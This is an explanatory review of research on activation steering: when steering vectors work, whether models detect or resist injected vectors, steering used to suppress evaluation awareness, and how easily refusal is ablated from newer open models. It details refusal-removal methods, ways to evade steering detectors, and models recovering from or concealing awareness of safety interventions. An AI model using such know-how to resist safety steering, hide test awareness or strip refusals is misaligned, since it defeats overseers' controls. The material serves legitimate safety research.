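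The prediction works at all because steering depends on whether the model's last step turns the steering vector into a higher score for the target word. "Even or odd" scored 0.27 in Gemma, but applying the last step to the steering vector itself put the word "odd" more than 13,000 places down the list of tokens, and steering towards "odd" did almost nothing.

The same reasoning helps in choosing which layer to steer. Classifiers trained on Gemma's activations could identify the target answers with over 93% accuracy at every layer, yet steering the early layers had no effect. Those layers contained the information, but not in a form that the model's last step could use. At layer 13, the middle of the network, a vector for Paris left the model's answers about London unchanged. At layer 22, it made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". For four of five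 kinds of question, the layer with the highest score was the best or very nearly the best one to steer. For the fifth, geography, the final layer scored highest, but steering barely worked there.

The paper also applied the score to Pythia, a family of models that differ in size but share their training data. The results for 23 concepts were as follows.

| Pythia model | Concepts scoring above 0.1 | Average rise in target probability | Correlation between score and steering effect |
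|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 5 | 1.1 points | 0.42 |
| 410M | 6 | 3.8 points | 0.71 |
| 1B | 7 | 2.2 points | 0.68 |
| 2.8B | 9 | 3.0 points | 0.86 |
| 6.9B | 9 | 3.7 points | 0.86 |

The paper calls the concepts in the second column steerable, but it counted them using the score rather than by steering. The measured effect of steering was as large at 410 million parameters as at 6.9 billion, so it is safer to conclude that more concepts became accessible as the models grew, up to 2.8 billion parameters, than that steering became stronger. The last column is more encouraging for forecasting because the score predicted steering much better in the larger models, though that improvement also stopped at 2.8 billion.

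Scores from one model can also predict steering in another. Scores from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters correlated at 0.85 with steering effects in Llama 3.1 8B, which fits Tan and colleagues' finding that the same behaviours tend to be steerable in different models. A user can therefore screen concepts on a small model to save compute, although nobody has shown that this works across a much larger gap in size.

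All of this applies to single-token answers. The score has no direct equivalent for flattery or caution, which can take many words to show.

### Does the direction matter?

A steering vector can pass every test of effectiveness for a reason its maker didn't intend. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* checks for this by comparing vectors of equal length. It uses function vectors for two tasks, turning verbs into the past tense in a Qwen model and translating English into Spanish in a Llama model. Shuffling the answers to the worked examples in each prompt hid the task, which the vector was supposed to restore.

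The researchers scored each edit by comparing its gain for the right answer with the gain from a much more thorough edit, which replaced the last token's activations at the chosen layer and every later layer with those from a correctly paired prompt. A score of 1 means the two gains were equal, and 0 means the edit being scored produced no gain.

The direction clearly mattered in Llama, where the translation vector scored 0.82 and four other directions of the same length scored between −0.32 and 0.09. In Qwen, the past-tense vector scored 0.54, but three other directions scored higher, between 0.61 and 0.67. Only a random direction did much worse, at 0.18.

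Two of those three directions were differences between activations on correct and shuffled prompts for the past-tense task itself, so their success is not surprising. The third was a function vector for a different task, and it still beat the past-tense function vector. Someone who tested only the past-tense vector would have seen it succeed and might have concluded that it represented the past tense. That belief would give them little basis for predicting what the vector will do elsewhere.

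The vectors' length may partly explain the result. Both were far longer than the natural change in activation between the two kinds of prompt, especially the one in Qwen. When the researchers shortened both to the natural length, the effects almost vanished. They tested one task and one layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there, so the results don't show how common the problem is or whether Qwen models are especially prone to it.

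### Checks before relying on a vector

The checks that take the least compute need only the activations used to make the vector. In Braun's tests, about 150 training pairs were enough for a stable vector in most cases. A user can compute directional agreement and d′ from those pairs and compare them with the values for a behaviour known to steer well in the same model. For single-word answers, *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* recommends giving up if the linear-accessibility score never reaches 0.05 and going ahead if it exceeds 0.1, though these thresholds may need adjusting for larger models.

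A vector that passes these checks still needs a trial on held-out prompts. The user should count how many prompts it shifts in the wrong direction, swap the answer letters, and repeat the trial with the finished product's system prompt. Testing a random vector and a vector for an unrelated task, both at the same length as the original vector, would expose the problem seen in Qwen.

Side effects have to be tested separately from the intended effect. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) finds that when one behaviour is steered, the size of the change in another depends largely on that other behaviour, but whether it gets stronger or weaker depends on how the two are related. A user could therefore make one list of the behaviours that change easily in a model, but would have to check the direction of change for each new steering vector.

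A classifier can also catch failures just after steering begins. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* trains one to compare activations with and without steering over the first six tokens of a response. It predicts whether the steering will be too weak, successful or so strong that it ruins the answer. On concepts absent from its training data, it scored about 0.7 on macro-F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both misses and false alarms. It caught around nine in ten cases of excessive steering but mistook 20% to 37% of successes for steering that was too weak.

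Strictly speaking, this is early detection rather than a forecast. Using the classifier to choose a steering strength for each prompt achieved about 98% of the success rate of trying every strength, while generating about 11% as much text.

None of the forecasting measures has a reported result on a model above 70 billion parameters. Braun's evidence comes from one 7-billion-parameter model, the linear-accessibility score has been compared with steering only on models of up to 8 billion, and the early-warning classifier covers models of 1.7 to 3 billion. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) tests other geometric predictors on models of up to 9 billion parameters, using directions found by sparse autoencoders (tools that break activations into simpler components).

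Researchers have also steered larger models. Wu, Zhao and Chen steered models of up to 72 billion parameters, and Anthropic's researchers changed the behaviour of Claude Sonnet 4.5 using directions for emotions. These experiments show that steering can work in large models, but not that anyone could have predicted where it would fail. For now, anyone steering a model of that size has to rely on held-out trials and equal-length controls, which don't depend on thresholds taken from smaller models.

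## Do more capable models notice and resist steering?

Some large models notice and resist steering, but unreliably. Noticing means detecting that something has altered the activations, and resisting means getting back to the task while the steering vector is still active. These abilities are separate, since training can raise detection above 95% in a mid-sized model without making the model any harder to steer. The evidence that either ability grows with size comes from only a handful of models.

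### Recovering in the middle of an answer

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered five chat models towards irrelevant topics while the models answered 38 everyday questions, such as how to organise a closet. They did this by adding a vector from a sparse autoencoder at every token of the response. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored each answer from 0 to 100. If an answer contained an explicit restart, such as "wait, that's not right", Haiku scored the text before and after the restart separately.

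In one example, the team steered Llama-3.3-70B towards body positions and asked it to explain how to calculate probability. The model began with standing, sitting and lying, which scored 0. Then it wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave an explanation that scored 75. The vector was still active during this second attempt, which included a stray reference to Snell's law, from optics.

Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of its responses and improved its answer in about half of those, a recovery rate of 3.8%. Llama-3.1-8B and three Gemma 2 models (2B, 9B and 27B) all stayed below 1%. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 responses. Vectors made from Wikipedia article titles gave Llama-3.3-70B a similar recovery rate, 3.6%, so the effect doesn't depend on sparse autoencoders.

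The 3.8% figure applies to a narrow range of steering strengths. The team set the strength separately for each vector so that first attempts would average 30 out of 100. In a test of other strengths, recovery was most common slightly below the chosen strength, and much stronger steering reduced the text to repetition.

McKenzie and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of size from those of architecture and training. They also steered the models at different depths: 41% of the way through the network for Llama-3.3-70B, which they chose because it gave better results, and 59% for Llama-3.1-8B. Steering earlier leaves more layers that can correct the disturbance, so some of the gap may come from the choice of layer rather than size. The count also omits responses that drift back to the question without mentioning the change. The team built an automated judge to detect these silent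 recoveries, but a manual check found that its scores were far too high.

These restarts can't explain why steering weakened with model size in Ali and colleagues' Llama 2 experiment, because it measured the probability of a single answer before the model had written anything to correct.

Prompting Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic raised its restart rate from 7.4% to 31.7% and its recovery rate from 3.8% to 14.8%. The larger models generally responded more to the instruction. The share of restarts that improved the answer stayed near half, so the instruction made restarts more frequent but not more likely to succeed. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction had a similar effect.

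### What sets off a restart

A restart might mean that the model detects the vector, or only that it responds to its own off-topic text. McKenzie and colleagues tested this by taking the first 500 to 2,000 characters of off-topic answers that Llama-3.3-70B had written under steering and giving them to the same model, without steering, as the start of its own answer. The model restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, depending on the length of the text, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. Off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart. In comparable runs, active steering reduced the restart rate to 2% to 3%, and only about half of those restarts improved the answer.

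The second control tested why the answer then stays on topic. A language model tends to write text similar to what came before, so a few on-topic sentences might keep the rest of the answer on topic. The team compared three kinds of text produced under steering, using 447 episodes in which Llama-3.3-70B had recovered.

| Text scored | Average relevance score |
|---|---|
| Steered text with nothing before it | 8.7 |
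| Steered text after an on-topic passage written without steering | 30.4 |
| The model's own steered text after its restart | 54.5 |

The on-topic passage raised the score by 21.8 points and the model's own recovery raised it by 45.8, so recent on-topic text accounts for about half of the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the model's own correction may give it better context than a generic passage, or that internal mechanisms may also help. The unexplained half may be smaller than it looks, because all 447 episodes were successful recoveries, while the other two sets of continuations were not selected for success.

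Some evidence suggests that features inside the model contribute to recovery. McKenzie and colleagues found 26 sparse-autoencoder features that responded differently to on-topic and off-topic answers. Setting these features to zero cut the restart rate from 7.4% to 5.5%, while zeroing random features with similar activity did not reduce it. But only some of the 26 were more active on off-topic text, and zeroing the others reduced recovery about as much. The researchers therefore do not claim to have found a circuit that monitors for distraction.

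### Noticing an injected concept

A test of whether a model detects steering has to rule out that the model is just reading its own output. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first published in October 2025) did this in experiments on Claude models. Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations and asked whether it detected one, then added the vector for a word such as "bread". A response counted as a success only if it was coherent and reported an injection before naming the right concept. This rule excluded a response in which the model denied noticing anything, wrote "amphitheaters" out of place, and only then reported an injection.

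At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time, and it raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The model usually didn't report weak injections. Strong ones took over its response. For example, a vector for "vegetables" produced the statement "fruits and vegetables are good for me". The same vectors did not make the model answer yes more often to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree doesn't explain the result.

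The model had been told what to look for, so it might notice steering less often in ordinary use. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 responses to injections suggested awareness of the concept.

Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable of the nine Claude models in the study, did best. Among the others, success did not correlate strongly with capability. Versions of the same model with different post-training sometimes behaved very differently, and some versions often reported injections that had not happened.

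Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced the ability to detect injections to post-training. The base version of Gemma 3 27B reported an injection in about 40% of trials that had one and 42% of trials that didn't, so it was not detecting injections. They also tested OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers have released copies from each stage of training. It did not detect injections reliably after ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, but it did after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. At that stage, false alarms fell to about zero.

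Macar and colleagues also found part of the mechanism in Gemma. By default, a set of "gate" features in later layers promotes the answer "no". An injected vector activates many features in earlier layers, which together suppress the gates and allow the model to answer "yes". When the team reset the main gates to the values they have without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. The most important gate responded much less clearly to injections in the base model.

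Low detection rates partly reflect what post-training has taught models to say. Ablating refusals raised the rate at which Gemma detected steering from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. The researchers suspect that refusal training teaches models to deny having thoughts or internal states. The effect of one edit may therefore depend on earlier edits. Adding a trained bias vector raised detection by about 75 percentage points on new concepts, with no false alarms.

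### Knowing that, or knowing what

Large open-weight models can often detect an injection without correctly identifying the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection test on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B with 821 concepts. At each model's best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 54% of coherent responses and Llama in 32%. Neither model correctly named the concept more than 14% of the time at any layer. "Apple" made up 75% of Qwen's wrong answers and was also Llama's most common wrong answer.

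The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words rather than words related to the injected concept, which suggests that the models could not read the content of the injection. Qwen's wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into its response, while its correct ones came later, after as many as 43 words on average at one layer. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped steering at the end of the question, detection hardly changed, but Qwen mentioned the injected concept much less often if the injection was in the middle or later layers. The most likely explanation is that the model first detects a disturbance and continued steering then pushes it towards the right word, so naming the concept may show only that the steering is working.

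The 54% figure probably includes some false claims. When the researchers injected concepts into Qwen and asked about other strange experiences, it said it could feel that it had hands in 29% of coherent responses at one setting. At many layers, it was as likely to report an injection into another model as into itself. At certain layers, including the one with the 54% rate, it still reported its own injections more often than it made these false claims. Neither model falsely reported an injection without steering, but Qwen had only 30 such trials and Llama 50. Zero out of 30 is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 10%.

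A model may detect an injected vector even when it denies doing so. In trials where the models answered no, their middle layers often favoured "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times more strongly than without an injection, but later layers suppressed this signal. Llama has more parameters than Qwen but reported fewer injections, so size alone does not determine how often a model reports one.

### Detection without resistance

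Models can learn to detect steering with little training. Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to report injected concepts. Before training, none detected more than 8.1% of them. Afterwards, Qwen2.5 32B detected 95.5% of injected concepts it had not seen in training and named 71.2% correctly. None of the models reported an injection when there was none.

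Rivera and Africa use a simple statistical model to explain when detection is possible. Suppose activations vary around their usual value with covariance Σ, and an editor adds a vector v at strength m. The signal-to-noise ratio available to an ideal detector is

SNR = m √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v)

Along a single direction, this is the size of the push divided by the usual variation. If activations typically vary by 2 units, a push of 1 gives a ratio of 0.5 and is hard to notice, while a push of 8 gives a ratio of 4 and is obvious. Under this model, detection should rise sharply with strength. In Gemma 2 9B, the detection rate rose from 0% at strength 0.5 to 56% at strength 1 and 94% at strength 2.

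In two model families, the larger model seemed easier to train to detect steering. The detection rate rose from 85.5% in Qwen2.5 7B to 95.5% in Qwen2.5 32B, and from 43.3% in Llama 3 8B to 86.9% in Llama 3 70B. But the Llama gap is unreliable, because Llama 3 8B reached 88% in a separate comparison of injection layers, at about the same depth. Gemma 2 9B also had a higher rate, 90.8%, than the much larger Llama 3 70B.

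Detection did not make models resist steering. Rivera and Africa steered five of the models towards plausible wrong answers to 150 factual questions. The last two columns show how often this produced the wrong answer, averaged over six steering strengths.

| Model | Detection after training | Steering success before training | Steering success after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 90.8% | 14.1% | 39.6% |
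| Qwen2.5 32B | 95.5% | 21.2% | 34.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 50.0% | 33.0% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.3% | 33.0% | 42.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.5% | 24.2% | 28.6% |

All five became easier to steer, but detection may not be the cause. Strong steering often made the original models incoherent, which counted as a failure to steer. At the highest strength, 55% of the original Qwen2.5 32B's responses made no sense. The fine-tuned models stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer instead.

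Fine-tuning also undid some of the model's safety training. Without steering, the fine-tuned Qwen2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests, compared with 1% for the original. When both were steered towards compliance, the fine-tuned model complied 32 to 36 percentage points more often at every strength, though much of that gap existed without steering. A comparison with a model fine-tuned for just as long on something else would show how much detection training itself contributes to the higher compliance.

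Rivera and Africa had trained the models to report steering, not to counteract it. Training them to answer correctly despite an injected vector might work better. Their detectors recognised only vectors that pointed in roughly the same direction as those used in training. They detected 1% of vectors made with principal component analysis, another way of extracting a direction from activations. Someone tampering with a model could therefore evade detection by building the vector differently.

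### Steering Anthropic's largest models

Steering still changes behaviour in far more capable models. Anthropic reports in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which covers the model's tests and risks, that steering with the direction for an emotion can shift the model's preferences and behaviour in ways that fit that emotion.

Some of the results are hard to anticipate, though. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of the card, steering towards positive emotions increased destructive actions, while steering towards negative emotions reduced them. Failure First, a site that also analysed the card, reports that features linked to transgressive actions encouraged those actions at low activation and suppressed them at high activation. Even if the model isn't resisting, then, an engineer who tests one strength could wrongly predict even the direction of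 the effect at another.

Developers also use steering to suppress evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Whether the model detects the steering matters most here, because the aim is to see how it behaves when it believes the situation is real. *Evaluation Awareness*, another summary of the card, reports that this steering made Mythos Preview more willing to cooperate with misuse but had limited effect on deception. Misaligned behaviour stayed below the rates of unsteered older models. The small effect on deception might mean there was little hidden deception to reveal, or that the steering did not fully suppress the model's suspicion.

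A model's text may not show whether it noticed the steering. Anthropic reports in its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model doesn't always say so when it is aware of being evaluated. Mythos Preview sometimes expressed concern about steering when an interviewer asked about its circumstances, but that concern is not evidence that the model can detect or resist steering.

In June 2026, Anthropic announced that it would use steering vectors, among other methods, to limit its public model Claude Fable 5's help with frontier AI development without telling users, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. It dropped the plan within 48 hours after a strong negative reaction, and such requests are now visibly redirected to a weaker model. People objected to the secrecy, so the reversal is little evidence of whether the steering worked.

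*Steering Might Stop Working Soon* predicts that suppressing evaluation awareness will become unreliable. Better models will recover from weak steering, it argues, while strong steering will still ruin their output, until no useful strength remains between the two. In its small Gemma 3 experiment, the range of useful strengths also narrowed with model size on two further factual questions, though this test covered only the three smaller models. One commenter objected that steering methods may improve along with the models, and the author replied that safety would then depend on continually finding better methods. Recovery in 3.8% of responses is too rare to eliminate the useful range by itself, but it shows that one of the two predicted effects, recovery from steering, does occur.

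### Who benefits from resistance

Resistance could protect a model from someone trying to steer it into harmful behaviour, but it could also undo steering meant to make the model safer. McKenzie and colleagues point out that the model cannot tell these cases apart.

At today's rates, recovery from steering probably hinders safety interventions more than it hinders tampering. If a model recovers in 3.8% of responses, someone seeking harmful output can discard those responses and generate new ones, whereas a safety intervention with the same failure rate would fail in 38 of every thousand responses. Recovery also comes after the model has begun to follow the vector, so the response may already contain harmful text.

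A company could add the instruction to stay on topic to the prompt of a model running on its own servers, where it might make tampering with the activations less effective. But anyone who has downloaded the weights can leave the instruction out and try to disable the features that support recovery. If the company itself uses steering as a safeguard, the instruction could work against that safeguard.

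All of this assumes that models resist safety-related steering as they resist steering toward irrelevant topics. McKenzie and colleagues did not test this, and they excluded abstract features because models have more trouble recognising those as out of place. A vector for honesty or compliance may therefore cause fewer restarts than one for body positions. To find out, a developer would need to run the intended vector on realistic prompts and read whole responses, since a test that stops after the first few words would miss a later recovery.

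## Is refusal harder to remove from newer and larger models?

Refusal is not consistently harder to remove from newer or larger models. In the most careful comparison of older and newer releases, only one of five newer models clearly kept more refusal after direction-based edits. A publicly available edited copy of that model refused almost nothing. Size is a poor predictor of how well a model resists these edits. How developers build a model and train it to refuse seems to matter more, though the best evidence on training comes from a very small model.

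### One direction in 13 models

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found a single refusal direction in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Two of the model families allow a comparison of sizes. The team gave edited models from both families 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test, and used an automatic classifier to count how many requests each model carried out. They ran the test with and without the default system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation.

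| Edited model | Requests carried out with the default system prompt | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

With the system prompt, larger Llama 2 models seem far more resistant to having refusal removed. Without the prompt, most of that resistance disappears, and the 70-billion-parameter model is no more resistant than the 13-billion one. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can leave the prompt out, so the last column is the better guide to how hard refusal is to remove. Qwen shows no clear trend in either column.

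Arditi and colleagues warned that their findings might not hold for larger or later models, and described the work as a proof that such a direction exists rather than a careful study of how to find it. They also did not know whether the direction represents refusal itself or something else, such as harm or danger.

### One direction or several

Later researchers have found more than one refusal direction. *Minionese* (2026), a paper on safety across languages, summarises two of the main challenges to the single-direction view, both from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions, which they call concept cones, and any direction in a cone can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, so a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it.

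Even if a model has several refusal directions, editing one could remove most of its refusal, because they may all feed into the same decision. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, 11 refusal directions typically had cosine similarities of only 0.4 to 0.6, yet adding any of them had nearly the same effect. The model refused more harmful requests and more harmless ones, in about the same proportion. The choice of direction mainly changed how the model refused, for example by citing a policy or by asking for missing information.

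Deleting directions had less uniform effects. Deleting the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. Those refusals must depend partly on something other than that direction.

In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) addressed the disagreement by measuring how many directions are needed to control a behaviour. They define a behaviour's steering dimension as the number of directions up to which control improves before levelling off. Control requires both that adding the directions produces the behaviour and that deleting them suppresses it. Refusal of harmful requests had a dimension of one. When a model was instructed to refuse everything, even harmless questions, five directions did not reliably control its refusals.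 In the smaller of the two models, deleting three or more directions also began to make the answers incoherent.

Removing one direction can therefore be enough to remove safety refusals, even if the model has many refusal directions. The evidence is limited, since Wang, Miehling and colleagues tested only a 3-billion- and an 8-billion-parameter model, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* covers three models of 7 to 9 billion. In newer and larger models, refusal could still be spread out in a way that one direction doesn't capture.

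### Five pairs of older and newer models

Some practitioners believe that this is already happening. The developer of an edit called arbitrary-rank ablation (ARA) reports that direction-based edits increasingly fail on the latest models, while ARA still works. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, put this to an independent test. (Abliteration is a common name for refusal ablation.)

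Young compared five pairs of models, each with an older model and a newer one released 9 to 23 months later. The models in four pairs have 22 to 32 billion parameters, and those in the fifth are smaller. Young edited every model with three or four direction-based methods, which remove one or a few directions, and with ARA, which adjusts whole weight matrices to meet a numerical goal. ARA is a borderline case of a training-free edit because it relies on optimisation rather than direct arithmetic.

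An automatic classifier, WildGuard, then labelled the responses to 972 held-out harmful prompts. A model's residual refusal is the share of these prompts it still refuses. Each figure in the table below is the newer model's residual refusal minus the older model's, in percentage points, so a positive number means the newer model refused more.

| Pair | Before editing | After direction-based edits (average) | The same, baseline-adjusted | After ARA | The same, baseline-adjusted |
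|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | −2.4 | +34.4 | +21.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 4 31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | +3.7 | −26.0 | −27.1 |
| OLMo 2 32B and Olmo 3.1 32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | +36.0 | −2.5 | −3.3 |
| Mistral Small 2409 and 3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −19.2 | −0.7 | −18.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +0.9 | +14.2 | −2.2 |

After direction-based edits, the newer model in each pair refused from 1 point less to 37 points more than the older one. The average increase across the four main pairs was 12.8 points (95% interval −13.9 to +39.5). After ARA, the difference ranged from 26 points less to 34 points more. Four pairs that vary this much can't establish a general trend.

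### The baseline adjustment

A newer model may keep more refusal after an edit only because it refused more to begin with. Qwen3.8-27B refused 89.9% of the harmful prompts before any edit, and Qwen2.5-32B refused 76.8%. That gives the newer model a head start of 13.1 points. After direction-based edits its lead was 10.7 points, which is slightly smaller, so these edits removed at least as much refusal from the newer model as from the older one. The baseline adjustment subtracts the head start:

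adjusted difference = difference after the edit − difference before the edit

The subtraction can overcorrect when an edit removes nearly all refusal. One edit to Mistral Small left 3.7% refusal in the older model and 7.2% in the newer one. The adjusted difference is −14.4 points, which makes the newer model look much easier to edit. But both models ended near zero, and the newer one's refusal rate fell further only because it started higher.

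Young therefore also calculated retention, the share of prompts refused by the original model that the edited model still refuses. By this measure too, only the OLMo pair shows a clear increase after direction-based edits. Retention was 43.4 points higher in the newer OLMo model than in the older one. It was 13.5 points higher in the newer model of the small pair, but the interval for that figure includes zero. In the other three pairs, the change was between −6.6 and +6.0 points.

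### How much a repeat run can change

The software that Young used searches for good settings partly at random, so editing the same model twice can give different results. Young could run each method only once on the large models but repeated all ten runs on the small pair. Residual refusal changed by a median of 9.4 points between runs and by as much as 25.2. In the small pair, ARA left 14.2 points more refusal in the newer model on the first run, but there was no difference between the models on the second.

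If dᵢ is the change between the two runs of method and model i, the standard deviation of a single run is

σ = √(Σ dᵢ² / 2n)

With n = 10, this gives about 9.2 points. Comparing an older and a newer model involves two runs, so the noise in the difference is 9.2 × √2, or about 13 points. Young treated a difference as larger than the noise if it was more than twice that, about 26 points. Only 5 of the 16 differences for individual methods in the main pairs exceeded that threshold.

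That calculation assumes equal noise at every refusal rate, which may be wrong, since a rate near zero has little room to vary. Young also tried a second assumption, under which the noise depends on the refusal rate p:

σ(p) = 0.83 × p × (1 − p)

This gives about 21 points at a refusal rate of 50% and 4 points at 5%. The ARA result for the large Qwen pair, a rise from 6.1% to 40.4%, passes the first test but fails the second, because twice the noise under the second formula is about 41 points, more than the 34-point rise. The Gemma decrease after ARA fails the second test for the same reason.

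The average OLMo increase of 36.9 points passes both tests. Averaging three methods reduces the noise, and twice the noise is only about 28 points even under the second assumption. Young's repeat runs do not favour either assumption. The OLMo result is still somewhat uncertain because the noise estimate comes from much smaller models. If the true noise is at the top of its likely range, the increase no longer passes under the second assumption.

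### Which prompts, and which judge

Of the 972 prompts, 772 came from public safety tests and 200 from a collection of malicious-code requests that Young had compiled. The newer OLMo model kept more refusal than the older one on both sets, by 45.2 points on the public prompts and 4.8 on the code prompts. The Gemma pair's small average increase of 4.7 points combined opposite results. The newer Gemma model kept 49.3 points more refusal on the code prompts but 6.8 points less on the public ones, so testing only one kind of prompt would have led to the wrong conclusion about Gemma in general.

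WildGuard's figure for OLMo calls for caution because the same developer made both models and trained them on some of the same data. But with a second classifier, from Alibaba, the OLMo increase was 32.3 points, close to WildGuard's figure. Nobody checked either classifier against human judgements of the edited models' responses.

The OLMo pair fits the ARA developer's claim well. The two unedited models refused almost equally often, but direction-based edits left much more refusal in the newer one, and ARA worked on both. One direction-based method left 3.6% refusal in OLMo 2 and 65.0% in Olmo 3.1, while ARA left 13.3% and 10.8%. In the large Qwen pair, ARA seemed to lose more effectiveness than the direction-based methods. However, this result comes from a single ARA run, and a public ARA version of the same Qwen model refused only 26.4% of the prompts, compared with 40.4% for Young's version.

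### Resistance to one search

Each search in this study tried 100 settings, and Young accepted only those that kept the edited model close to the original on one measure. The residual refusal figures therefore reflect what a limited search found and are weak evidence of what a determined person could achieve.

Public copies edited by other people refused much less often than Young's. Young's most effective edit of Qwen3.8-27B left it refusing 14.0% of prompts, while a public version refused 1.4% of the same prompts. For Olmo 3.1, the rates were 10.8% and 0.7%. The public versions differed more from the original models, but their average scores on ability tests were within a point of the originals'. So in practice, refusal offers almost no protection in the one newer model that clearly resisted direction-based edits.

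Similarly, the simplest direction-based edit failed completely on Gemma 4, where refusal was 89.3% before the edit and 90.1% after it. ARA reduced refusal to 0.6%. A developer who had tried only the first method might have announced that the model was resistant to tampering.

### Size, architecture and training

Young's main pairs compare models of roughly the same size, so they test the effect of model generation, not scale. In *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026) compared 24 open models with 0.6 billion to one trillion parameters. They found that size did not predict how much refusal an edit removed, while the safety-training method and the architecture were better predictors. They identified refusals by searching for set phrases. All three work for Cracken AI, which wants less restricted models for its own security work.

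Phrase matching is a rough measure of refusal in edited models. In Young's study, counts of refusal phrases near the start of each response agreed with WildGuard on average, but for a typical edited model they differed by 7 points, too high for some models and too low for others. Searching full responses counted 8.4 points more refusals, largely because edited models often add a disclaimer to an answer that complies. Errors this large could easily change the ranking of two similar models, but they are less likely to hide a strong trend with model size.

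A model's architecture can make an edit incomplete for reasons unrelated to safety. In the Gemma and OLMo models that Young tested, each attention or MLP block's output passes through a normalisation step before it joins the residual stream. This step multiplies each dimension by its own learned factor, which can bring back part of a direction that an edit has removed.

Suppose the refusal direction in a two-dimensional stream is (1, 1), and an edited block outputs (1, −1). The output has no component along the refusal direction, because their dot product is 1 − 1 = 0. If the normalisation step then doubles the first number, the output becomes (2, −1) and the dot product becomes 2 − 1 = 1. Some of the refusal signal has returned, even though the weights were edited correctly.

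When Young adjusted one direction-based method to allow for this, residual refusal fell by 4.2 points in Gemma 2, 19.9 in Gemma 4, 3.1 in OLMo 2 and 7.5 in Olmo 3.1. The newer model of each pair had therefore looked more resistant than it was. But the adjustment narrowed the OLMo gap for that method only from 61.4 to 57.0 points, so this quirk of the architecture explains little of the OLMo result. Young did not adjust the other direction-based methods.

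Training is the more likely explanation for OLMo, though nobody has confirmed it. Young cites an experiment on a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, in which training on refusals with more varied opening words spread the change in activations over more directions and made single-direction edits less effective. Young did not measure whether the same spread occurs in Olmo 3.1, or whether later layers compensate for the edit, which could produce the same result.

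More safety training does not automatically spread refusal out, either. Young cites a study in which adversarial safety training of a 7-billion-parameter model moved refusal to an earlier layer but kept it in only a few dimensions. (Some developers also train models specifically to withstand refusal ablation.)

### Safety in pretraining

Instead of adding safety only during fine-tuning, a developer can build it into the pretraining text itself, and Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, tested whether this makes refusal harder to remove. They used six versions of SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, whose developers had changed the pretraining data step by step. The ingredients were

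- filtering out unsafe text
- rewriting unsafe text as educational or cautionary material
- labelling text with tags that mark harmful content
- adding dialogues in which an assistant refuses.

All six versions have the same size and architecture, so comparing them isolates the effect of training better than comparing commercial releases does. The team removed a refusal direction from each version and compared its answers to 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts before and after the removal.

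The model that combined filtering, rewriting, tags and refusal dialogues changed least after the edit and still refused most of the harmful prompts. The model with only filtering and rewriting refused the most prompts before the edit but lost many of those refusals afterwards. A model can therefore look safest in an ordinary test and still be easy to edit. Adding either tags or refusal dialogues to the rewritten text made refusal harder to remove.

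Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that training on refusals alone is the most fragile approach. Their experiment supports this only indirectly, because none of the six versions used refusal dialogues without the other ingredients. The nearest comparison is the standard SmolLM2 chat model, which had no safety pretraining and lost much of its refusal. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that mixing ingredients spreads safety over more of the model's internal features, which is plausible, but they measured refusals and not where the features lie.

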